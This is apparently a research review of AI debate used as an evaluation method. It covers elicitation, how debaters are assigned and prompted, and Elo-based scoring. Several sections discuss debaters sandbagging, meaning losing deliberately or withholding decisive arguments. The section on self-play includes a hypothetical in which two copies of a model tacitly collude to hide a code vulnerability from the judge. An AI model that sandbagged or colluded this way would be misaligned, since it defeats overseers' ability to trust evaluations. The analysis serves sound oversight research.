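# Debater elicitation and sandbagging when debate is used only for evaluation

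## How a debate tests a model, and why the debaters' effort matters

Debate is a method for checking an AI system's answer to a question that the checker could not settle alone. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's decisions as the reward. Many later experiments have used it only as a test. In these debate evaluations, the judge's choice serves as a measurement and is not used to train either debater.

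The measurement depends on how well the two debaters argue. A debater can argue below its ability because the evaluator did too little elicitation, which is work to bring out that ability, such as improving the prompt. It can also do so on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In either case, the judge reads a weaker debate than the models could have produced and may pick a different answer.

An early experiment had this difficulty. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran the same kind of debate with people and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Most of the human participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Human judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. With human debaters, they chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which the judge talks to a single adviser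 who has no opponent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges chose correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

The transcripts suggest that debate looks useless in the GPT-4 figures because GPT-4 debated poorly. Its debates contained about 127 characters of new quotation from the story per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what it quoted was a repeat, compared with 3% for the humans. Judges also rated it lower than the humans at answering its opponent's points. Michael and colleagues allowed that they might not have optimised its prompt heavily enough. The samples were small, though, and judges' accuracy with GPT-4 debaters (78%) did not differ significantly from their accuracy with human debaters (84%).

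The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a positive result with AI debaters on the same dataset. They used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, tuned the prompts for persuasiveness, and had each debater draft sixteen arguments and submit the one that a scoring model rated highest. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while an AI judge reached 76% and 54%. The model, the prompts, the sampling and the judges all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most. But the 2023 null result clearly doesn't hold for AI debaters in general.

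Weak debaters are only one possible cause of a null result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the gain was small or absent.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The format beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI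 Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied the judge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). An evaluator who gets a null result therefore has to consider the task and the judge as possible causes, as well as the debaters.

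### One debate, step by step

In the setup that Michael and colleagues introduced and Khan and colleagues adapted, the debaters are experts because only they can read a certain text, so they need not be cleverer than the judge. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debate runs as follows.

1. The evaluator takes a question from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The texts here are science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The questions come from the hard subset, which most readers with 45 seconds got wrong and readers with unlimited time got right.
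2. The evaluator keeps two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and gives each debater one to defend. The debater with the correct answer is the honest side and the other is the dishonest side, whatever either model believes.
3. Both debaters receive the full story. The judge receives only the question and the two answers.
4. Each debater reasons in a private scratchpad and then writes an argument of at most 150 words. It may quote the story. A program compares every quotation with the text and marks exact matches as verified and anything else as unverified.
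5. The debaters write at the same time. Each then sees what the other wrote and replies, for three rounds in all.
6. The judge reads the transcript, under instructions to trust only verified quotes, and picks an answer. An AI judge does this twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because such judges tend to favour one position on the page.

One of the published transcripts is about a girl called Teena who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The correct answer is that they prospect for uranium and eat lunch, and the wrong one is that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way. The dishonest side quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains isotopes. The honest side went back to the story and found a line from Teena's mother that places the lesson at dinner, after the hike. The human judge put 85% on the correct answer. Verifying the quotations would not have been enough, since both sides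 had quoted accurately, so the judge needed a debater who noticed that the isotope passage came from the wrong scene.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The evaluator assigns the consultant the correct answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and may reward those that only sound true. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer so often.

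Skill also affects consultancy differently from debate. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. So part of the reason debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 is that GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, which made consultancy look good.

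### Why training differs from evaluation

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, and that line is good evidence about the whole tree only if each debater made its best move at every turn. If Bob does not think of the expedited passport, or thinks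 of it and keeps quiet, the judge chooses Alaska, and the transcript does not show that Alice's objection had an answer.

The same point has a compact mathematical form. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge, having read question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, sides with Alice. With best play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. A real debate contains one reply. If it is Bob's strongest, a statement that survives it would have survived the others too. If it is not, the judge has learned only that the statement survives one mediocre reply. Irving and colleagues also prove that, given enough rounds, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems. That theorem assumes optimal play throughout.

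They knew that no practical system plays optimally, and they called the hope that nearly optimal play is also honest "far from a solid argument." They also wanted the debaters to be roughly equal in skill, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

Training pushes debaters towards the equilibrium. Each verdict becomes a reward, so losing arguments grow rarer, and each side faces an opponent that is also improving. But training rewards whatever wins, which can include undesirable tactics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a rebuttal, written for a deliberately weakened judge, in which the debater resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. Kenton and colleagues state that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal.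 Neither their experiments nor those of Carro and colleagues involved such training, though Kenton and colleagues offer theirs as a proxy for it.

In an evaluation, a debater's only instruction to win is in its prompt. Khan and colleagues use the instruction "Your goal is to persuade the judge that your answer is correct." A model that follows this instruction poorly loses some debates, but losing doesn't change the model. Its earlier training may even make the instruction harder to follow. Developers train most chat models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this hampers the dishonest side.

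Debaters can play well without being trained to debate. In the one experiment of the 2018 paper, two untrained programs argued over which digit an image showed, taking turns revealing pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations of the debate. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. Search on that scale is infeasible for arguments in ordinary language, but a debater can do a modest version of it by drafting many arguments and keeping the best one.

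Training does not rule out deliberate underperformance either. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out an argument that a developer might one day make that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training, for example by never using certain good counterarguments, so that training cannot reinforce them. They concede that nobody currently knows how to guarantee this. A developer can at least look for the reward a debater loses by holding back in training, but a debater in an evaluation has no reward to lose, so that sign is absent.

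### A verdict on the answer, or a score for the debaters

People run debate evaluations for two purposes. The first is to find the right answer or, when the researchers already know it, to measure how often debate leads the judge to it. The studies described so far have this purpose. The second is to measure how good the debaters are. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), for example, turns question-answering benchmarks into debates and ranks the models by their wins. In one test, four models debated before seven different judges. Six judges produced the same ranking. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, which could hardly tell the debaters apart.

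Any underperformance by a debater makes its score wrong, but the verdict can still be correct despite a good deal of underperformance, provided that the honest side makes the point that matters. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence of full effort. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate in which a debater can slant its reports slightly to serve a hidden aim without hurting its chance of winning. Many different transcripts lead to the same right answer, and some of them leave out things the judge would have wanted to know.

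Two measures that recur in this literature are win rate and judge accuracy. The win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap answers, then average the results. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play, with copies of one model on both sides. An evaluator needs an answer key to compute judge accuracy, but not to compute a win rate.

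The third measure, the Elo rating, comes from chess. It gives each debater a number, fitted so that differences between the numbers predict win rates. To study truth as well as skill, Khan and colleagues gave every model two ratings, one for when it argues correct answers and one for when it argues incorrect ones. The predicted chance that the judge sides with the correct answer is then

P(correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_incorrect − E_correct)/400)),

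where E_correct is the rating of the debater defending the correct answer and E_incorrect that of its opponent. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points for the correct side gives about 64%, a lead of 200 about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

Khan and colleagues' AI judge reached 76% accuracy, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 200 rating points for the correct side. If a bad prompt had lowered only the honest side's rating by 200 points, the formula would put the judge's accuracy at 50%, the same as chance. If it had lowered only the dishonest side's rating by that amount, accuracy would have risen to 91% with no improvement in the judge or the protocol. Ratings also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues found that debaters' ratings are closer together under weaker judges, because those judges are worse at telling a good argument from a bad one.

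### Which side falls short, and why

A model may perform below its true ability because the evaluator's methods fail to bring that ability out (under-elicitation) or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) uses "elicitation" for any technique that recovers the model's true ability, whatever the cause of the shortfall.

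*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates sandbagging from two things that can look like it, ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and refusal on safety grounds. Refusal is harder to spot in a debate when the debater doesn't openly decline to defend its answer. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of argument consistent with its assigned side.

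Models can also sandbag for different reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back on safety-critical work, such as a security review, which an overseer usually has to check without an answer key. Both can happen in debate. A model can hide how persuasive it is, which makes the debaters' score inaccurate, or withhold the argument that would expose a false answer, which makes the verdict unreliable.

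The table sets out what happens to the verdict when one side falls short and the other argues at full strength.

| | Poor elicitation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side falls short** | The judge rejects correct answers that a better-prompted debater would have defended. Accuracy comes out too low, and debate looks less useful than it is. | The judge accepts false answers because the model let them stand. Accuracy comes out too low, perhaps only on the questions where the model chose to lose. |
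| **Dishonest side falls short** | The judge picks the correct answer against feeble opposition. Accuracy comes out too high, and debate looks harder to fool than it is. | Accuracy again comes out too high. The evaluator trusts the judge to resist false arguments that the model was able to make and did not. |

Poor elicitation and sandbagging move accuracy in the same direction, so an evaluator cannot tell from the accuracy figure which one is the cause. Both debaters can also underperform in the same debate, as GPT-4 probably did in 2023. The effects on accuracy then partly cancel, so a respectable 78% may result from a weak case for the truth and a weaker one against it.

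A weak honest side is the best documented of these faults. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues read every debate that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common fault was a weak argument from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotes.

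In one of these debates, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. The story has two visitors, one looking for a source of meat and the other scouting for thrill-seeking tourists, and the debaters disagreed about which was Paul. A few lines later, Paul complains that the tourist trade could spoil a lot of good meat, which shows that he is the one looking for meat. Instead of quoting that line, the honest debater kept repeating a poor quotation, and the judge picked the wrong answer. Nothing suggests that GPT-4-Turbo lost on purpose, but a model that did could have written the same transcript.

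## Choosing which model argues each side

Before a debate, an evaluator has to decide which model defends which answer. The simplest choice is self-play, which puts two copies of one model on opposite sides. In cross-play, two different models debate each other, and the evaluator usually repeats each debate with the sides swapped. Cross-play also covers debates between two versions of one model elicited differently, such as one that drafts a single argument and one that keeps the best of sixteen. Some newer designs let a debater choose its own position.

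Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in self-play but used cross-play to rate debaters. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of sampling and revision, and no debater debated itself.

### Two copies of one model

Self-play gives both sides the same base ability. If the prompts and sampling also match, the strength gap is zero, so the evaluator can't mistake the effect of a stronger model on the honest side for a benefit of debate.

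Self-play also keeps a judge's preference for one model's style from helping either side, because both arguments come from the same model. Kenton and colleagues noticed that two judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that judges favour arguments from their own family of models.

The two copies are still not evenly matched, because one usually has to defend an answer the model doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) recorded the opinions of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had every pair of models debate both sides of each question. All four models earned higher Elo ratings when defending their own opinion. On questions with a right answer, reluctance to argue a falsehood can add to the difference.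 Self-play accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the model knew the answer, since the side it believes has the advantage even when that belief is wrong.

Self-play also does not cancel the advantage of defending the easier answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which studies how debaters and judges improve with general ability, points out that this advantage may be unrelated to which answer is true.

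Two copies of a model also tend to miss the same things. If the model overlooks the sentence that settles a question, the honest side never quotes it and the dishonest side never has to answer it. Buhl and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computation. Researchers have proposed training debaters with a reward that would make such arguments lose, but that remedy is not available when debate is used only for evaluation, because there is no training reward to change.

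Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, works out how much a second model's different knowledge could be worth. In this theory, every answer has a quality score. K is the best score that the better-informed debater could reach alone, and η (eta) measures the relevant knowledge that only the other debater has. Debate then improves on the better debater by

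Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

Two models with the same knowledge have η = 0, so debate adds nothing. If K is 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 when η is 0.1, but 0.2 when η is 0.6. A sixfold increase in private knowledge therefore increases the gain about thirtyfold, which is a reason to look for an opponent that differs substantially from the first model.

The formula assumes that debate brings out everything either debater knows, but an evaluator cannot take that for granted. Michael and colleagues noted that they had not shown this in their own experiments. Young also compares debate with a single model that is already trying its best to answer well. Khan and colleagues compared it with consultancy, a much weaker baseline, so their finding that two copies of a model help a judge does not contradict the theory.

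*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) reports a test of whether different prompts can make copies of the same model notice different things. The test used cooperative debate, in which several models discuss a problem and the majority answer counts. Panels made up of copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, worked on 262 hard mathematics problems. One panel had identical prompts. In the other, the prompts asked for careful, critical or concise work, and the randomness of the sampling also varied. The varied panel's majority was right on at most 63.74% of problems, compared with 67.94% for the identical panel. This result gives no support to the idea that changing the prompts can substitute for using a different model, but it covers only one small model on one kind of task, and no copy was assigned to oppose another.

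Two copies of a model can share unintentional blind spots, but they may also share a motive to hide something from the judge. For example, a model might want a hole in the login function to go unnoticed when two copies of it debate whether some code is safe to release. The copy on the "unsafe" side complains about slow database queries and missing comments. The copy on the "safe" side answers both complaints well, and the judge approves the code. The copies don't need a secret signal to coordinate, because each can work out for itself that it should avoid mentioning the login function. The "safe" side has no reason to bring up the hole anyway, so the judge depends on the "unsafe" side to reveal it, and that copy has the same motive to hide it.

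Engels and colleagues concede that their debate setup assumes two debaters who really oppose each other, and that advanced models might instead collaborate to deceive the judge, but they leave this problem out of scope. Any self-play evaluation makes the same assumption. Instructing each copy to win does not ensure that the copies oppose each other, because a model willing to sandbag is also willing to ignore that instruction.

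### Two different models, with the sides swapped

In the login example, a second model without the first one's motive could expose the hole when arguing the "unsafe" side. The drawback is that the two models may differ in strength.

Take a model X with a rating 100 points above that of model Y, and suppose that arguing the correct answer is worth 150 points to either of them. When X has the correct answer, the two advantages add up, and the honest side leads by 250 points. When Y has it, X's greater strength works against the truth, and the lead shrinks to 50. The Elo formula turns these leads into judge accuracy:

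| Honest side | Dishonest side | Honest side's lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 150 + 100 = 250 | 81% |
| Y | X | 150 − 100 = 50 | 57% |
| Average of the two | | | 69% |
| X | X | 150 | 70% |

An evaluator who happened to have X argue for the correct answer every time would report 81% and think debate worked very well, while one who always had Y argue for it would report 57%. Swapping the sides and averaging gives 69%, close to the 70% from self-play.

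The average comes out slightly low because the Elo curve flattens as a lead grows, so the honest side gains less when X argues for it than it loses when X argues against it. The shortfall is trivial for a gap of 100 points but grows as the gap widens. If X were 300 points stronger, accuracy would be 93% with X on the honest side and 30% with X on the dishonest side, for an average of 61%. Swapping therefore works well only when the two models are fairly close in strength.

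Even then, it corrects only the average. Each verdict still depends on which model drew which answer, and someone who wants to know whether a particular piece of code is safe gets only one verdict. The evaluator can debate each question twice, with the models swapping answers, but then has to decide what to do when the verdicts conflict. Given the numbers in the table, the verdicts would conflict on about 46% of questions if the two verdicts on each question were independent. In about three-quarters of these conflicts, the judge would have sided with X both times.

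Real conflicts are probably rarer, because a judge often favours the same answer whoever defends it. In one format of Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different models, sides and orders of presentation. On average, about 85% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same position. These were questions of opinion, so the judge could already favour one answer. Verdicts should depend more on who is arguing when the judge relies on the debaters to learn what is in a story.

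Conflicting verdicts after the models swap sides can still be informative. If X is generally the stronger debater, but the judge finds the truth on certain questions only when Y defends it, X may have a blind spot on those questions or be holding back. Swapping sides exposes this only if Y doesn't have the same problem. Two models trained on much the same data may well share a blind spot, and two different models might also collude.

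Speaking order can also affect the judge's decision. In a sequential debate, unlike a simultaneous one, the second speaker reads the other debater's latest argument before replying and gets the last word. In the same 2025 experiment, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates, so the bias may depend on the judge or the kind of question. An evaluator who runs sequential debates between X and Y can guard against this bias by running each question four times, with each model arguing each answer in each speaking position.

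### Letting a debater choose its position

With fixed sides, the evaluator assigns each debater an answer regardless of which one the model would choose. In practice, a person often already has a model's answer and wants to know whether to trust it. Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate to study this situation. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked the question directly. The other, the antagonist, defends the alternative.

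The researchers tested open debate by sorting the results of ordinary self-play, without running new debates. Both debaters in their main experiment were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so one copy in each debate was already defending the model's own answer. The researchers labelled that copy the protagonist, but the debaters did not know which of them it was.

The protagonist had the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, on 84% of questions without such a text, and on 71% of questions with images. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge catches the protagonist's mistakes, because a judge who always sided with the protagonist would score 88% on the first group without catching any.

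Kenton and colleagues therefore separated the questions the protagonist got right from those it got wrong. They compared open debate with open consultancy, in which the protagonist argues for its own answer without an opponent. Judges did slightly better with consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better with debate when it was wrong. In consultancy, the protagonist persuaded judges about equally often in both cases, so an opponent was most useful when the protagonist was wrong.

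This way of sorting relies on the model's direct answer being sincere. If a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, the copy defending that answer becomes the protagonist, and the evaluator records an ordinary mistake. The antagonist is a copy of the same model, so it may not try hard to correct the wrong answer.

Models that choose their own side may not choose the one they believe. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's recorded opinion, then asked which position it wanted to defend. For instance, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when given no description of the judge. An evaluator who wants the choice to reveal what the model thinks should therefore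 tell it nothing about the judge.

Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic design gives debaters more freedom than open debate does. The proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree, and neither can change position afterwards. The judge rules only on whether the solution is correct, so debaters who agree win or lose together. Neither debater has to argue against its own assessment, which removes the disadvantage that fixed sides create for a model that tends to answer honestly.

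The freedom to agree also means that a wrong solution may face no opposition. Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic, and when the critic erred, it usually endorsed a wrong solution. A sandbagging critic could protect such a solution just by agreeing with it, which is easier than losing an argument on purpose and looks the same as an honest error.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) is a blog post by the same researchers. One reader objected that its design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading system with extra steps, and that work on overseeing AI needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their form of debate "is not adversarial." They suggested that a different way of assigning rewards might make the game work, but this would matter only if the debaters were being trained.

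*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a blog post on debates about pictures, also recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. It warns, however, that if both commit to that answer at the start, the judge learns very little from the evidence they then reveal. It suggests delaying a debater's commitment until all the evidence has been revealed.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary debate with disagreement resolution. Both start with two models that have given different answers to an expert-level exam question. In ordinary debate, each model defends its own answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the specific point on which they differ, and either one may adopt the other's answer after each round. Judges were 62.1% accurate with disagreement resolution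 and 49.2% accurate with ordinary debate.

A simplified version of their formula shows where the gain comes from:

accuracy ≈ P(both end on the correct answer) + P(they still disagree) × q,

where q is the judge's chance of picking the correct answer when the models disagree. The formula assumes that the judge accepts whatever the models agree on. With fixed sides, they always disagree, so accuracy is simply q. Suppose that q is 60%, and that with free movement the models agree on the correct answer half of the time, agree on a wrong one 15% of the time, and otherwise still disagree. Accuracy is then 50% + 35% × 60% = 71%.

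By the same formula, if the models shared a motive to sandbag that turned ten percentage points of correct agreement into wrong agreement, accuracy would fall to 61%, and the judge would see no more disagreement than before. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions, and they say that both methods would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. That seems a little generous to their own method. With fixed sides, one model has to object to a wrong answer, and even a half-hearted objection gives an evaluator more to examine than a quick agreement does.

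### Debates that rank the debaters

When the debates are meant to compare models, the evaluator has to use cross-play. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, a 2025 benchmark that ranks models by their wins, gives one model, Pro, the official answer to an exam question. The other, Con, is told that the official answer is wrong and has to construct and defend an alternative. Con chooses the alternative itself, so it doesn't have to defend an obviously silly option. The judge does not know which answer is official. After at least two rounds, the judge either names a winner or asks for another round. If there is no winner after five rounds, Pro wins.

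The tournament is a double round robin, in which every model debates every other model in both roles. With eleven models and 50 questions, that makes 5,500 debates, and each model takes part in 1,000. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins, Claude 3.5 Sonnet second with 718, and Mistral 7B last with 230. If one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third, with one marginal exception among the 55 pairings.

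Sandbagging directly affects such a score. If DeepSeek V3 had deliberately lost half of the debates it won, it would have finished with about 380 wins, close to models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Its ten opponents would have shared about 380 unearned wins. This would also have distorted the scores of honest models, especially those that had lost to DeepSeek most often.

The pattern of losses might reveal careless sandbagging. The top nine models ranked the same by wins as Pro as they did overall, so a model that deliberately lost in only one role would stand out. A model that deliberately lost only to certain opponents would disrupt the consistent order. But a model that lost slightly more often in both roles and against all opponents would look like a weaker model.

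Self-play cannot reveal any of this. When a model debates itself and the results are averaged over both sides, its win rate is 50% however well it argues. Judge accuracy may not change either. Suppose X, from the worked example, argues 200 rating points below its full strength on both sides. Against Y, its average win rate falls from about 62% to 38%. In self-play, both copies drop by 200 points, so the honest side still leads by 150 and accuracy stays at 70%. Accuracy might fall somewhat in practice, since Khan and colleagues found that the truth advantage is smaller for weaker debaters, but the evaluator would notice only if they knew what accuracy to expect from X at full strength.

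An evaluator can't tell from a low cross-play score alone why a model did badly, so they might compare it with the model's score on the same questions in an ordinary exam. Most of the eleven models ranked within a place or two of their exam position, so a large drop would be suspicious. However, another experiment from the same benchmark shows that a model can produce such a mismatch without sandbagging. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, and its exam accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. It had memorised the answers without getting better at arguing for them, and it won only 46% of its debates against the original version.

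## Prompting both sides to argue as well as they can

Once an evaluator has chosen the debaters, the easiest way to make them argue better is to improve their prompts. The prompts should draw the best case out of both sides, but one that works for one side may fail with the other.

### What a debater's prompt contains

Khan and colleagues' prompt, which Kenton and colleagues adapted for their own tasks, begins with the rules of the debate and a rubric. The rubric lists what earns credit with the judge (verified quotes, new arguments and convincing replies) and what loses it (unverified quotes and repetition).

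The prompt next gives the question and the two answers, labelling one as the debater's own and the other as its opponent's. Khan and colleagues then insert a prewritten reply, presented as the debater's, confirming which answer it will defend. After this they add the story, the transcript so far and a request for the next argument.

The advice on using the private scratchpad changes with each round. In the first round, the debater considers what a judge who has not read the story needs to know. In the second, it lists the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument, and in the third, it works out replies to the opponent's criticisms. Without this advice, debaters often repeated their own case and ignored the other side's.

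The prompt also sets a word limit, because AI judges prefer longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues had debaters write 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length. They chose a target of 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150. Before they enforced a limit, they could not tell whether a change had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

A single word in a prompt can matter. Kenton and colleagues found that models asked for "quotes" often copied only dialogue, and extracted nothing from articles without characters, so they changed the word to "passages". An evaluator who kept the original wording might have concluded that the models were bad at finding evidence.

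Both studies also used different wording in their debate and consultancy prompts. The consultant's prompt, unlike the standard debater's, includes advice that winning is the main objective, "not absolute honesty", and a reminder not to concede. This could make consultants argue more boldly than debaters for wrong answers, which would make debate look better than it should in the comparison. Neither study measured the effect, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by giving both roles the same permission to mislead.

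### Tuning by win rate

Khan and colleagues improved their prompts by holding tournaments. Each tournament ran one model with four prompts on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They looked for the prompt with the highest Elo rating, which they could find without an answer key.

They advise against tuning prompts for judge accuracy, even when the correct answers are available. A better prompt may strengthen both sides equally and leave accuracy unchanged. Worse, accuracy can rise because the dishonest side starts to give up.

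For example, suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates when both sides use prompt A. Prompt B produces equally good arguments, except that a debater with the wrong answer concedes 20% of the time, and the judge then always picks the correct answer. When both sides use B, accuracy is 20% + 80% × 70% = 76%, so B looks like the better prompt. But when B debates A, it wins 70% of the time with the correct answer and only 80% × 30% = 24% of the time with the wrong one. Its average win rate is 47%, which correctly shows that B is the worse prompt.

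The scratchpad helped most among the features that Khan and colleagues tested separately. The ready-made confirmation helped Claude 2.1, mainly by reducing concessions. The rubric helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all. Some changes that had worked on Claude 2 failed on GPT-4-Turbo, so the researchers began tuning on both models together. In cross-play, tuning a prompt on only one of the two debaters could by itself make them differ in strength.

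A tuned prompt is also fitted to the judge used to select it. In a small trial with human judges, a Claude 2.1 debater and a GPT-3.5 debater produced very similar results, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. An evaluator who plans to use human judges should therefore test the final prompts with them before relying on an AI judge's ranking.

### Concessions and refusals

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt, apart from the assigned answer. They had tried giving the dishonest debater its own prompt with tips on deception. Accuracy went up, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the incorrect answer. Separate prompts can also create differences in style that give the answer away to the judge, and the evaluator has to know the correct answer to assign them.

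Even when both sides had identical prompts, the models that Khan and colleagues used in 2023 and early 2024 conceded far more often when arguing for the incorrect answer, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. The researchers attributed this to the models' honesty training. Rephrasing a small part of the consultant's prompt also caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

Debaters conceded more often when asked to revise their arguments after reading a critique, because a critic could raise objections that the dishonest side could not answer. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by repeating the assigned answer in the revision request and letting the debater ignore criticism that would undermine its case. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and the researchers then used the original version. If these refusals come mostly from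 the dishonest side, that side more often loses the benefit of revision.

The choice of questions helped more than the wording of the prompt. A long story usually contains some lines that seem to support the most tempting wrong answer, so the dishonest side had evidence to quote. Khan and colleagues had less success with exam-style datasets such as MMLU, where a convincing proof of a wrong answer is hard to write. Debaters on those datasets often conceded or pointed out errors in their own solutions, and no change to the prompt stopped this.

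Kenton and colleagues generally drew the wrong answer at random from a question's other options. A random option is probably less plausible than the most tempting one, so their dishonest side may have had a harder job. They found that the correct answer was easier to argue for, especially on tasks without a source text. Some of that advantage could come from how they picked the wrong answers, as well as from the models' honesty training.

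Both groups suggest using helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. These models are well suited to testing how well a judge resists false arguments, since they should argue the dishonest side without reluctance. They are less suited to scoring a model that the public uses, because the helpful-only version may be much more willing to mislead than the public one.

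Researchers still guarded against concessions when they used newer models. In a 2025 study of models' beliefs, discussed next, Carro and colleagues told debaters in every round that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their stance.

### Arguing against the model's own belief

A debater that never concedes may still argue less persuasively for a position it rejects. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found this with all four of the models it tested. It used subjective questions, which have no answer key, so belief could not be confused with correctness.

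They started with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what each model believed, they asked it every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its position.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In simultaneous debates, the overall Elo ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. The strongest model beat the weakest in 80% of their debates.

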